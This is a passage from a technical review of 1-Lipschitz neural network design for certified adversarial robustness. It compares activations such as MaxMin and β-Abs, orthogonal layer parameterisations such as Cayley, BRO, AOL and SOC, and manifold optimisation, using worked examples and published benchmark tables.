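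The benefit of MaxMin also depends on the linear layers. In another test, the researchers used three-layer 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate a distance between real and generated images of digits. Such networks can only underestimate this distance, so a higher estimate is better. When the researchers divided the weights by their spectral norm, the estimate was 0.95 with ReLU and 1.36 with MaxMin. When they used orthogonal weights instead, the estimates were 1.40 and 2.16. Switching to MaxMin alone helped about as much as switching to orthogonal weights alone, and doing both more than doubled the estimate.

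### β-Abs

MaxMin is equivalent to an absolute value between two rotations. Take the pair (x₁, x₂) = (1, 3):

1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂)/√2 = (−2, 4)/√2.
2. Taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (2, 4)/√2.
3. Rotating back gives (3, 1), which is the sorted pair.

In general, the last step produces the maximum of x₁ and x₂, (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2, and their minimum, (x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)/2.

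LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. At β = 0.5, it is MaxMin without the rotations before and after the absolute value. The learned orthogonal matrices on either side of the activation can perform those rotations. A higher β makes the network more nonlinear, and β = 0 makes the activation the identity.

Hu and colleagues compared the two activations in a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters. The table shows clean accuracy and CRA in per cent.

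| Activation | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4 | 72.7 | 42.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 | 21.4 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 43.8 | 21.7 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 42.3 | 56.5 | 43.2 | 20.8 |

The best setting, β = 0.75, beats MaxMin by 0.5 to 0.8 points. MaxMin and β = 0.5 can represent the same functions but still differ by 0.2 to 0.3 points, so part of the gain probably comes from training or chance. The paper gives no error bars, and with 10,000 test images, a CRA of 73% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. β = 0.75 comes first in every column, but the columns for each dataset describe the same trained networks, so they are not independent evidence.

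The sample code in the paper's appendix mistakenly multiplies β by the height of the feature map instead of the number of channels. On a 16×16 map with 2,048 channels and β = 0.75, it would take the absolute value of 12 channels instead of 1,536. The certificate would still be valid, but the network would be almost linear.

### Householder activations

MaxMin can also be seen as a reflection. If the second value of a pair is larger than the first, MaxMin reflects the pair in the diagonal, which swaps the two values. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, let the network learn where to place the mirror. For a vector v of length 1, their Householder activation leaves z unchanged if v·z is positive and otherwise outputs

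z − 2(v·z)v,

the reflection of z in the hyperplane perpendicular to v. MaxMin is the case v = (1, −1)/√2. In practice, the activation works on pairs of channels, with one learned angle per pair, and starts out as MaxMin.

Singla and colleagues also prove that if a continuous activation consists of orthogonal linear pieces, neighbouring pieces must differ by a reflection in the hyperplane where they meet. This is because the two pieces must agree on that hyperplane, and the only orthogonal maps that leave every point of a hyperplane in place are the identity and the reflection in it.

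The table shows CRA at 36/255, in per cent, for networks of different depths. The CIFAR-100 networks all use the same modified last layer.

| Layers | CIFAR-10, MaxMin | CIFAR-10, Householder | CIFAR-100, MaxMin | CIFAR-100, Householder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.2 | 60.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 33.3 | 34.3 |
| 15 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| 20 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 33.5 | 34.2 |
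| 25 | 60.2 | 61.5 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| 30 | 59.1 | 59.9 | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| 35 | 58.5 | 61.1 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| 40 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 29.7 | 32.8 |

The Householder activation helps most at 40 layers, where it adds 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. But 40-layer networks do worse than shallower ones with either activation. At the best depth for each activation, CRA on CIFAR-10 is 61.9% for both, and on CIFAR-100 the Householder activation raises it from 33.5% to 34.3%. The paper's text reports a gain of at least 4.46 points on CIFAR-100, but this includes the effect of the new last layer.

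A Householder activation on a pair of values is MaxMin with a rotation before and after it, so it does not let a network with freely chosen orthogonal matrices represent any new functions. Its benefit must come from easier training or from compensating for linear layers that cannot perform these rotations.

### What MaxMin networks can and cannot represent

Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output arbitrarily closely on any closed and bounded set. When the distance between inputs is Euclidean, the theorem requires each row of the first weight matrix to have a length of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix to add up to at most 1. It does not limit the spectral norms of the weights.

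The choice of norm matters because the proof combines two networks by running them side by side and taking the maximum or minimum of their outputs. Stacking their first matrices leaves the length of each row unchanged but can raise the spectral norm by a factor of √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether the theorem also holds with spectral norms.

The theorem's other limit is that it covers only a single output. Anil and colleagues extend it to several outputs only for the ℓ∞ norm, and Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown. A separate network can be trained for each of m outputs, but *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) notes that the combined network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant may be √m times larger. The effect on a classifier's certified radius is smaller. If each score is individually 1-Lipschitz, the difference between two scores has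 a constant of at most 2, so the certified radius is margin/2 instead of margin/√2, whatever the number of classes.

In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert (2023) found a simple N-shaped function that MaxMin networks cannot represent when all spectral norms are at most 1. The function equals x + 1 for x ≤ −1/2, −x for −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, and x − 1 for x ≥ 1/2.

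Far from zero, this function rises almost as fast as its input. It rises by 198 between −100 and 100, an average slope of 0.99, and the average approaches 1 over longer intervals. A network with absolute values cannot do this, because the first time it folds a coordinate, any two inputs at equal distances on either side of the fold get the same value in that coordinate. The distance between them shrinks by a fixed factor, however far apart they are, and later 1-Lipschitz layers cannot restore it. The same holds for MaxMin, because it is an absolute value between two rotations.

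Under the constraints of Anil and colleagues' theorem, MaxMin can represent the function max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1) exactly. The first layer then has weights 1, −1 and 1, so each row has length 1, but the spectral norm of the weight matrix is √3.

Prach and Lampert's proof relies on inputs arbitrarily far from zero, so it leaves the question open for bounded inputs. To test that case, they also trained three-layer networks to fit the function between −3 and 3. After 1,000 passes through the data, the MaxMin network still visibly failed to match the function's shape.

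The N-activation applies an N-shaped function to each value. For learned numbers a ≤ b, it outputs x − 2a when x is below a, −x when x is between a and b, and x − 2b when x is above b. The slope is always 1 or −1, so the activation preserves the gradient's length. Networks with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function with one input and one output, but the proof does not cover functions with more inputs.

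The N-activation's extra expressive power hardly improved certification. Prach and Lampert compared it with MaxMin on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using three kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer. CRA at 36/255 was higher with the N-activation in seven of the nine combinations, but the changes ranged from −0.6 to +0.9 points and averaged +0.2. They conclude that limited expressiveness may not matter much in practice.

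Initialisation had a much larger effect. With one kind of layer on CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy was 60.7% when the activations started as alternating absolute values and identities, 56.8% when they started at random, and 51.2% when they all started as the identity. The activations' learned parameters also needed a lower learning rate than the weights.

### Certification in ℓ∞

Preserving the gradient's length is not enough against attacks limited by the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞). In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) study networks in which the absolute values in each row of every weight matrix add up to at most 1 and the activation acts on each value separately. They prove that when such a network approximates the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, or any other order statistic, its error on some input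 is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d). Always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, so for large d these networks are hardly better than a constant. The result also covers the absolute value. β-Abs cannot replace MaxMin here because that would require a 45-degree rotation, and the absolute values in each row of that rotation add up to √2, which exceeds the limit of 1. MaxMin computes the maximum of two numbers directly, but for some functions of d values it needs a depth proportional to d. The theorem helps explain the success of an earlier design whose neurons output the ℓ∞ distance between their input and a learned vector, since two layers of these neurons can represent any order statistic on a bounded set. It also led Zhang and colleagues to SortNet, a more general design based on sorting.

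### Choosing an activation

For Euclidean certificates, MaxMin is a safe default, and β-Abs with β = 0.75 is a good alternative if orthogonal layers mix the channels before and after it. Neither adds learned parameters. β-Abs is also simple to run on a GPU because it doesn't pair channels. A Householder activation is worth trying in a plain network that has to be very deep. The N-activation has the strongest theoretical case of the four, but it needs careful initialisation and its own learning rate, and the average gain is only 0.2 points.

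Most of the measured differences between these activations are below one point of CRA, so other parts of the design deserve attention first. In Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks, removing the requirement that the last layer's rows be perpendicular raised CRA at 36/255 by 1.7 to 4.7 points. None of the three CRA comparisons includes ReLU, so they do not show how many points a certified classifier gains by replacing it. The case for replacing ReLU rests on Anil and colleagues' theorem and their measurements of slope and fit.

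## Dense and convolutional layers

MaxMin and β-Abs preserve the gradient's norm during backpropagation, so only the linear layers can shrink it. Square orthogonal layers avoid this shrinkage, and several matrix formulas can keep a dense layer orthogonal throughout training. Convolutions are harder to keep orthogonal, and the methods for doing so differ widely in speed and memory use.

### Power iteration and spectral normalisation

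Power iteration (also called the power method) estimates the largest singular value of a weight matrix W without computing the others. It starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates and the length of Wv approaches that value.

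Suppose W has singular values of 1 and 0.9, and power iteration starts from a vector v with equal parts along both directions. After ten rounds, its estimate of the largest singular value is 0.9986. If the singular values are 1 and 0.1, one round gives 0.99995. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a final certificate needs more care than a training step. Weights change little between training updates, so a program can reuse v and run only a few rounds each time.

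Spectral normalisation divides W by an estimate of its largest singular value, which leaves the ratios between the singular values unchanged. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1 is already normalised, but it still shrinks inputs along its weaker direction tenfold. If the layer diag(1, 0.1) comes before the layer diag(0.1, 1), the product of their Lipschitz bounds is 1, but together they multiply every input by 0.1. Certified radii computed from the product bound are then ten times smaller than those from an exact bound.

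Rescaling a network after training does not help, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the bound, so training has to take the bound into account.

### Regularisation or constraint

Lipschitz regularisation leaves W unconstrained and puts the bound into the loss. Tsuzuku and colleagues' margin training and Leino and colleagues' GloRo both do this. GloRo adds an artificial class to the classifier's output, whose score is the highest that any rival of the predicted class could reach within the target radius, according to the bound. If the artificial class scores highest, the network cannot certify its prediction at that radius. Training applies cross-entropy loss to the enlarged list of classes, so the correct class has to beat this worst-case score. A later variant, EMMA, adjusts the scores of all the wrong classes instead (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Certified Robustness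 via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*).

Regularisation needs little more than power iteration, and the finished layer is an ordinary matrix. However, it only works with a loss that contains the bound, and the product of the bounds over many layers can become very large. LiResNet, a regularised network, occasionally overflowed when Hu and colleagues trained it on ImageNet in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, so they had to use 32-bit numbers.

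With a Lipschitz constraint, the optimiser updates a matrix V of free parameters, and a formula turns V into a weight matrix W whose spectral norm is at most 1. This works with any loss. After training, W is computed once and stored, so a constrained dense layer runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Parseval networks are trained with a penalty on the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty, with the right step size, is identical to one step of Björck iteration, the first formula in the next table. But training takes only a few of these steps per update, so W comes close to orthogonal without any guarantee.

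### Formulas for a dense layer

In the table, A stands for V − Vᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A.

| Construction | Weight matrix W | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Björck iteration | Start at V and repeat W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)) | Two matrix products per step |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | One matrix inverse |
| Matrix exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | One matrix product per further term |
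| Inverse square root (LOT) | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) | About ten steps of Newton's method |
| Cholesky | V(Lᵀ)⁻¹, where VᵀV = LLᵀ and L is lower triangular | One factorisation |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Inverse of a smaller matrix |
| AOL rescaling | VD, where D is diagonal and D_ii = (Σ_j \|VᵀV\|_ij)^(−1/2) | One matrix product |

The first six formulas make W orthogonal, though Björck iteration, the exponential and LOT do so only in the limit. AOL guarantees only that no singular value exceeds 1. For a square matrix with c rows, the number of operations each formula requires grows like c³.

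**Björck iteration** replaces each singular value σ of V by σ(3 − σ²)/2 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.15, then 0.22, then 0.33, and reaches 0.999996 after nine steps. If no singular value exceeds 1 at the start, no step raises any above 1, so stopping early still gives a 1-Lipschitz layer, but one that shrinks inputs along some directions.

**The Cayley transform** is easy to follow on a 2×2 matrix. Let V have the rows (2, 1) and (0.5, 3).

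1. Subtracting the transpose gives A, with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0).
2. I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
3. I + A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and its inverse has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
4. The product of the matrices from steps 2 and 3 is W, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

The two columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so W is a rotation, by about 53 degrees. The diagonal of V has no effect on W. The optimiser can change the off-diagonal entries to reach any rotation of the plane except the half-turn, which would require infinite entries in A, but it cannot reach a reflection.

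**The matrix exponential** of the same A is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Programs often sum only the first few terms of the series. Stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix with rows (0.875, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.875) and columns of length 1.008. Unlike a truncated Björck iteration, a truncated exponential can therefore stretch distances slightly.

The exponential covers only the orthogonal matrices with determinant 1, which excludes reflections. Flipping the sign of one row of W gives the rest. Su, Byeon and Huang (2021) chose the exponential for their layers in *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* because, they mistakenly write, it covers all orthogonal matrices.

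Multiplying V by the **inverse square root** of VᵀV gives the orthogonal matrix closest to V, which is also the limit of Björck iteration. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) computes the inverse square root with Newton's method. It starts from Y = VᵀV and Z = I, and each step replaces Y with ½Y(3I − ZY) and Z with ½(3I − ZY)Z. In exact arithmetic, VZ equals the Björck iterate at every step.

Z converges to the inverse square root, and Y converges to the square root. Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, and Lai and colleagues both incorrectly state that Y converges to the inverse square root. For V = 0.5, Y goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and Z goes from 1 to 2, so only multiplying V by Z gives 1.

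Lai and colleagues also found that LOT can fail numerically. When they initialised V with a common random method instead of the identity matrix, the result was still not orthogonal after 50 steps, five times the recommended number. A certificate that assumes an orthogonal layer may then be invalid.

**The Cholesky formula** needs no iteration. Substituting it into WᵀW gives L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I, so W is orthogonal. The method is a form of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which keeps the direction of the first column and makes each later column perpendicular to those before it. The columns of V must be linearly independent.

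**The block reflector**, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025 as BRO, builds the weight matrix W from a tall matrix V with m rows and n columns. W flips the sign of every vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. When V has one column, W is the reflection used in the Householder activation. For example, if V = (1, −1), W swaps the two coordinates. Computing W requires inverting only an n × n matrix, which saves time when n is small. If n = m, W is always −I, so the layer cannot learn anything.

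A single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. Its W is always symmetric, which rules out the 53-degree rotation above. This limit seems to do little harm in a deep network. When Lai and colleagues varied n from m/8 to 3m/4 in networks of two widths on CIFAR-100, CRA at 36/255 changed by only half a point. The value they describe as best, n = m/2, gave the highest clean accuracy, but in both networks it gave the lowest CRA at all three radii. For certification, the smaller rank n = m/8 looks like the better choice. In the wider network, it reached 40.2% at 36/255 and took 1.6 minutes per epoch, compared with 39.7% and 2.8 minutes for n = m/2.

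**AOL** (almost-orthogonal Lipschitz) multiplies each column i of V by a factor D_ii, giving the weight matrix VD. Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced it in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. To see why VD is 1-Lipschitz, let w = Dx for any vector x. The squared length of Vw is the sum of (VᵀV)_ij w_i w_j over all i and j. Since 2|w_i w_j| is at most w_i² + w_j², this sum is at most Σ_i (Σ_j |VᵀV|_ij) w_i². The factors D_ii are chosen so that this bound equals Σ_i x_i², the squared length of x.

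The exponent must be −1/2, but Hu and colleagues print −1 in their summary of earlier methods. If V is half the identity matrix, VᵀV is I/4. The correct exponent gives D = 2I and W = I, while −1 gives D = 4I and W = 2I. The layer would then double every distance, and a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 would be false.

AOL can improve on spectral normalisation, but not for every matrix. For W = diag(1, 0.1), AOL's factors are 1 and 10, and the rescaled matrix is the identity. The matrix with rows (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) also has singular values of 1 and 0.1, but AOL leaves it unchanged because its columns are nearly parallel. Prach and Lampert rely on training to avoid such matrices. Layers with nearly parallel columns produce outputs that vary less, which makes the loss harder to reduce, so the optimiser tends towards perpendicular columns. Hu and colleagues report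 that AOL layers end up nearly orthogonal.

### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution is also a linear layer, but its matrix is usually too large to handle. For 64 channels of 32×32 positions, the matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, or more than four billion entries.

The spectral norm of a convolution can differ from that of its kernel reshaped into a small matrix with one row per output channel, so bounding the reshaped matrix's norm does not put the same bound on the convolution's. For example, a single-channel 3×3 kernel whose nine entries are all 1/3 reshapes to a row of length 1. With circular padding, the convolution turns an image in which every pixel is 1 into one in which every pixel is 3, which triples the image's length. For the same reason, a reshaped kernel with perpendicular rows does not make the convolution orthogonal.

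The convolution's norm can differ from that of the reshaped kernel because the windows overlap, as with pooling. A pixel belongs to nine windows, so by the √n rule the convolution's norm is at most three times that of the reshaped kernel. Dividing the kernel by 3 is always valid but too strict for many kernels. For example, a kernel with a single entry of 1 only shifts the image, and dividing it by 3 would shrink the signal to a third. If the stride equals the kernel size, the windows do not overlap and the two norms are equal. Any formula from the table then works on the reshaped kernel, and Lai and colleagues downsample this way.

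Regularised networks can avoid the problem, because power iteration works for convolutions too. The vector v becomes an image, and each round applies the convolution and then its transpose. Constrained networks need either the Fourier transform or a special way to build the kernel.

### The Fourier route

The Fourier transform expresses each channel as a sum of waves, and with suitable scaling it preserves all distances. A convolution with circular padding acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the values of the c channels by a c × c complex matrix. An s × s image has s² frequencies, and the singular values of the convolution are the singular values of all s² matrices combined. For the kernel with nine entries of 1/3, the matrix at frequency zero is the single number 3, so the convolution multiplies a constant image by 3.

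The convolution is therefore orthogonal exactly when the matrix at every frequency is unitary (the complex counterpart of orthogonal). The Cayley, LOT and BRO layers apply their formulas to the s² matrices separately.

This route has four costs.

1. **Computation.** The work grows with the number of frequencies. Consider a 3×3 convolution with 256 channels on a 32×32 map and a batch of 256 images. The ordinary convolution takes about 155 billion multiplications. From the formulas that Lai and colleagues give, constructing the weights takes roughly 9 billion more with BRO at half rank, 17 billion with the Cayley transform and 690 billion with ten steps of LOT.
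2. **Full-size kernels.** Even if V is a 3×3 kernel, the orthogonal kernel generally covers the entire image. Programs therefore keep the weights in the frequency domain, at inference as well. In the same example, this means up to 67 million complex numbers instead of 590,000 real weights, although a symmetry halves that number.
3. **Complex arithmetic.** Hu and colleagues point out that training frameworks do not support complex numbers at low precision. The layer therefore cannot use the fast 16-bit arithmetic of current hardware.
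4. **Circular padding.** LOT and BRO reduce the wrap-around at the image's edges by adding a border of zeros before the transform and cropping it afterwards. Neither step lengthens the signal, so the layer stays 1-Lipschitz, but cropping discards a little of it.

### Building the kernel directly

Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) builds an orthogonal kernel out of small orthogonal pieces. Each piece splits the channel directions into two groups, leaves one group in place and moves the other by one pixel. This is LipNeXt's operation Rᵀ S R with a single shift, and it preserves distances for the same reason. Two horizontal pieces (1×2 kernels) and two vertical pieces (2×1 kernels), combined with an orthogonal matrix that acts at every position, make a 3×3 kernel. BCOP learns five matrices for this and applies Björck iteration to each. Constructing the kernel is slow, but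 it is an ordinary 3×3 kernel that runs at full speed after training.

Su and colleagues show that every one-dimensional orthogonal convolution is a product of such pieces. For images, their design covers only separable convolutions, which apply one filter along the rows and another along the columns.

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the exponential series to a convolution. It makes a kernel K skew-symmetric and computes

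x + K⋆x + K⋆K⋆x/2 + K⋆K⋆K⋆x/6 + …,

where ⋆ stands for convolution. Prach and colleagues describe the standard settings as five terms in training and twelve at inference, with K scaled to a norm of 1. The terms left out then add up to at most 1% of the input's length in training and about two billionths at inference. A certificate computed with the twelve-term version is therefore off by a negligible amount, but one computed with the training version may not be. SOC needs several convolutions per layer, and programs run them anew for every image because the combined kernel would be too large to store usefully.

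The convolutional form of AOL uses one scaling factor per input channel, computed from the convolution of the kernel with itself. The amount of computation this takes does not depend on the image size, and the factors can be merged into the kernel after training.

### Stride and dilation

Besides strided convolutions, some networks use dilated ones, which spread the kernel's entries apart so that a small kernel covers a large area. Su and colleagues extend the frequency condition to both, and to grouped convolutions, which process separate sets of channels independently.

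For a strided convolution, the relevant matrix is the one obtained by first moving each group of pixels into the channels. For a dilated convolution, the matrices are those of the original kernel at other frequencies. A kernel that is orthogonal at every possible frequency, as BCOP kernels are, therefore stays orthogonal when dilated.

A strided kernel can also be larger than its stride. For example, an orthogonal 2×2 convolution with stride 1 can be merged with a following 2×2 convolution with stride 2 whose reshaped kernel has perpendicular rows of length 1. The result is a single 3×3 kernel with stride 2 that is 1-Lipschitz and preserves the length of the gradient. Adaptive orthogonal convolution (Boissin et al., 2025) supports both stride and dilation.

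These options matter most outside classification. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained a Lipschitz-constrained network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Its design resembles DeepLabV3, which relies on dilated convolutions. The network computes certificates for 1024×1024-pixel images in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing.

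### Optimising on the manifold

With all the formulas for W, training has to compute W from V and backpropagate through the formula at every step. Manifold optimisation avoids this by storing only W and changing the update rule so that W stays orthogonal. The rule has to change because the orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it.

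Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The basic update is:

1. Compute the skew-symmetric matrix A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2.
2. Replace W by W · exp(−ηA), where η is the learning rate.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new W is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

LipNeXt uses this method with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry. Large models need small learning rates, which make the exponent small too, so Hu and colleagues save time by cutting the exponential's power series short. They choose where to stop from the exponent's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They stop after the squared term if the norm is below 0.05, after the cubic term if it is below 0.25, and after the fourth-power term if it is below 1. For larger norms, they compute the full exponential. An update then needs at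 most five extra matrix multiplications.

Each shortened series introduces a small error. For a 2×2 matrix and an exponent just below 0.05, one update lengthens the columns by about two parts in ten million, and a thousand such updates lengthen them by about 0.02%. LipNeXt therefore replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of every epoch. It finds this matrix with a singular value decomposition, which is slow but runs only once per epoch.

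LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a technique that moves the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is not usually orthogonal. For instance, the average of I and −I is zero. LipNeXt therefore adds up the exponents of the recent steps, halves the sum and applies the result to the older matrix.

In an ablation with the 256-million-parameter network, removing either the projection or Lookahead lowered CRA at 36/255 slightly. Without the projection, it fell from 73.2% to 72.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.1% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100. Without Lookahead, it fell to 72.4% and 43.5%. Hu and colleagues do not report how far the unprojected matrices drifted. If their singular values rose above 1, a certificate based on a Lipschitz constant of 1 would be invalid, so any network trained this way needs a final projection.

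The main algorithm in the paper has two errors, so a programmer should not copy it literally. It exponentiates the projected gradient directly, which is not skew-symmetric unless W is the identity, and it divides by Adam's second moment instead of its square root. The update above avoids the first error if the program computes Adam's averages from A.

The method saves considerable training time. On eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, while a BRO network with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. The main restriction is that the method works only on matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for k × k convolution kernels, so LipNeXt mixes positions with shifts.

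### The layers compared

Networks in papers on new layers usually differ in size and training time, which makes the results hard to compare. In 2024, Prach and colleagues compared seven kinds of layer using the same architecture, loss and training time. They trained networks in four sizes, from 1.5 to 100 million parameters, for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each combination with 16 trial runs. The networks had MaxMin activations and no separate skip connections.

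The table shows CRA (in per cent) at 36/255 after 24 hours, for the best of the sizes tested. CPL and SLL are layers with a built-in skip connection. Imagenette is a ten-class selection of larger photographs from ImageNet.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | not reported |
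| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

A training epoch took about three times as long with SOC as with ordinary convolutions, and only slightly longer with CPL. AOL and SLL were also close to ordinary speed in small networks. Cayley, LOT and BCOP were much slower and needed far more memory as the networks grew. The largest LOT network did not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU. At inference, AOL and BCOP ran as fast as ordinary convolutions, while SOC was slow because it cannot store its combined kernel.

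Exactly orthogonal layers did not consistently rank higher. Cayley and BCOP came near the bottom despite being orthogonal, and CPL, which is not, came second on both CIFAR datasets. Prach and colleagues also found no sign that layers which may shrink their input suffer from vanishing gradients. They suggest that starting close to the identity helps. SOC, CPL and SLL contain a skip connection, AOL and LOT start as the identity, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. The pattern is only rough, since LOT beat SLL on all three datasets where both ran. The pattern also suggests that a better initialisation might have improved the Cayley and BCOP results.

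BRO came out a year later. Lai and colleagues compared it with six alternatives by replacing only the convolutions in the main part of LiResNet. They trained with additional images from a diffusion model, four million for CIFAR-10 and one million for CIFAR-100. The table shows CRA in per cent.

| Layer | Convolutions | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
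|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 68 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| SOC | 12 | 83 | 78.2 | 54.1 | 48.9 | 27.8 |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 12 | 83 | 78.1 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 27.6 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 27.5 |
| SLL | 12 | 83 | 76.8 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 27.0 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 | 76.6 | 53.3 | 47.4 | 26.9 |
| LOT | 2 | 59 | 76.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 26.3 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that BRO is the best choice overall. But the top three layers are within 0.2 points of one another at 36/255, which is less than the sampling error on 10,000 test images, and at 108/255 on CIFAR-100 BRO is behind SOC, regularisation and Cayley. Because of memory limits, they also used fewer convolutions for Cayley, Cholesky and LOT, so the table is a better guide to what each layer achieves on given hardware than to its quality at equal depth. Cayley was only 0.6 points behind BRO on CIFAR-10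 with half as many convolutions.

The choice of layer mattered less than the training data. The best and worst layers differed by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. A BRO network of the same size reached 70.6% without the additional training images, 7.7 points less than with them.

On ImageNet, replacing most of the regularised convolutions with BRO layers raised CRA at 36/255 from 37.1% to 37.6%. Switching the downsampling layer to ℓ2-norm pooling had already raised it by the same amount, from 36.6% to 37.1%.

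BRO has a clearer advantage in speed. In a ten-layer network on CIFAR-100, at the largest width tested, LOT took 4.7 times as long as BRO to train. SOC trained about 18% faster than BRO but took almost eight times as long at inference. CRA at 36/255 was 36.7% for BRO, 36.1% for LOT and 35.5% for SOC.

Hu and colleagues reproduce the LiResNet comparison and add two LipNeXt networks with 256 and 512 million parameters, which reach 79.2% and 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. Their size may explain much of their lead. In a fairer comparison, between networks of similar size trained without additional images, LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reaches 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and 41.3% on CIFAR-100, while the BRO network with 68 million reaches 70.6% and 40.2%.

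### What to choose under which budget

For dense layers, the Cholesky formula is a good default. It is exact and needs no iteration, and Lai and colleagues use it in their larger CIFAR networks. The amount of computation matters little because a dense layer has only one matrix instead of one per frequency.

For convolutions, the choice depends on the scarcest resource:

- **Training memory.** Lipschitz regularisation is the natural first choice, because it nearly matched BRO and avoids large matrices in the frequency domain. A designer who needs a guarantee at every training step can use AOL, but in the 2024 comparison it was about five points behind SOC on CIFAR-10.
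- **Inference speed.** AOL, BCOP and regularised convolutions all end up as ordinary kernels. SOC is a poor choice here.
- **Training time, with memory to spare.** BRO with a rank of an eighth or a quarter of the width gives strong results and avoids LOT's numerical problems.
- **Hardware for hundreds of millions of parameters.** Manifold optimisation with shifts has the best published results of these methods and works with 16-bit numbers. It requires a network built from square matrices, so it cannot simply replace the convolutions in an existing design.

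## Residual layers

Ordinary image classifiers use skip connections to make dozens of layers trainable. In a certified network, however, the addition rule gives a block x + f(x) a Lipschitz bound of 2 even if f is 1-Lipschitz. Twelve such blocks have a product bound of 4,096, so a margin of 1 certifies a radius of only 0.00017.

The addition rule can greatly overestimate a residual block's constant. If f(x) = −x/2, the rule gives 1.5, but the block computes x + f(x) = x/2, so its constant is 0.5. Over twelve such blocks, the bound is about 130 and the true constant about 0.0002. The rule is exact only if f can stretch a change in the input by its full constant without changing its direction. If f rotates the plane by 90 degrees, x and f(x) are perpendicular, so the block's constant is √2, while the rule gives 2. For twelve of these blocks, the true constant is 64 and the bound is 4,096.

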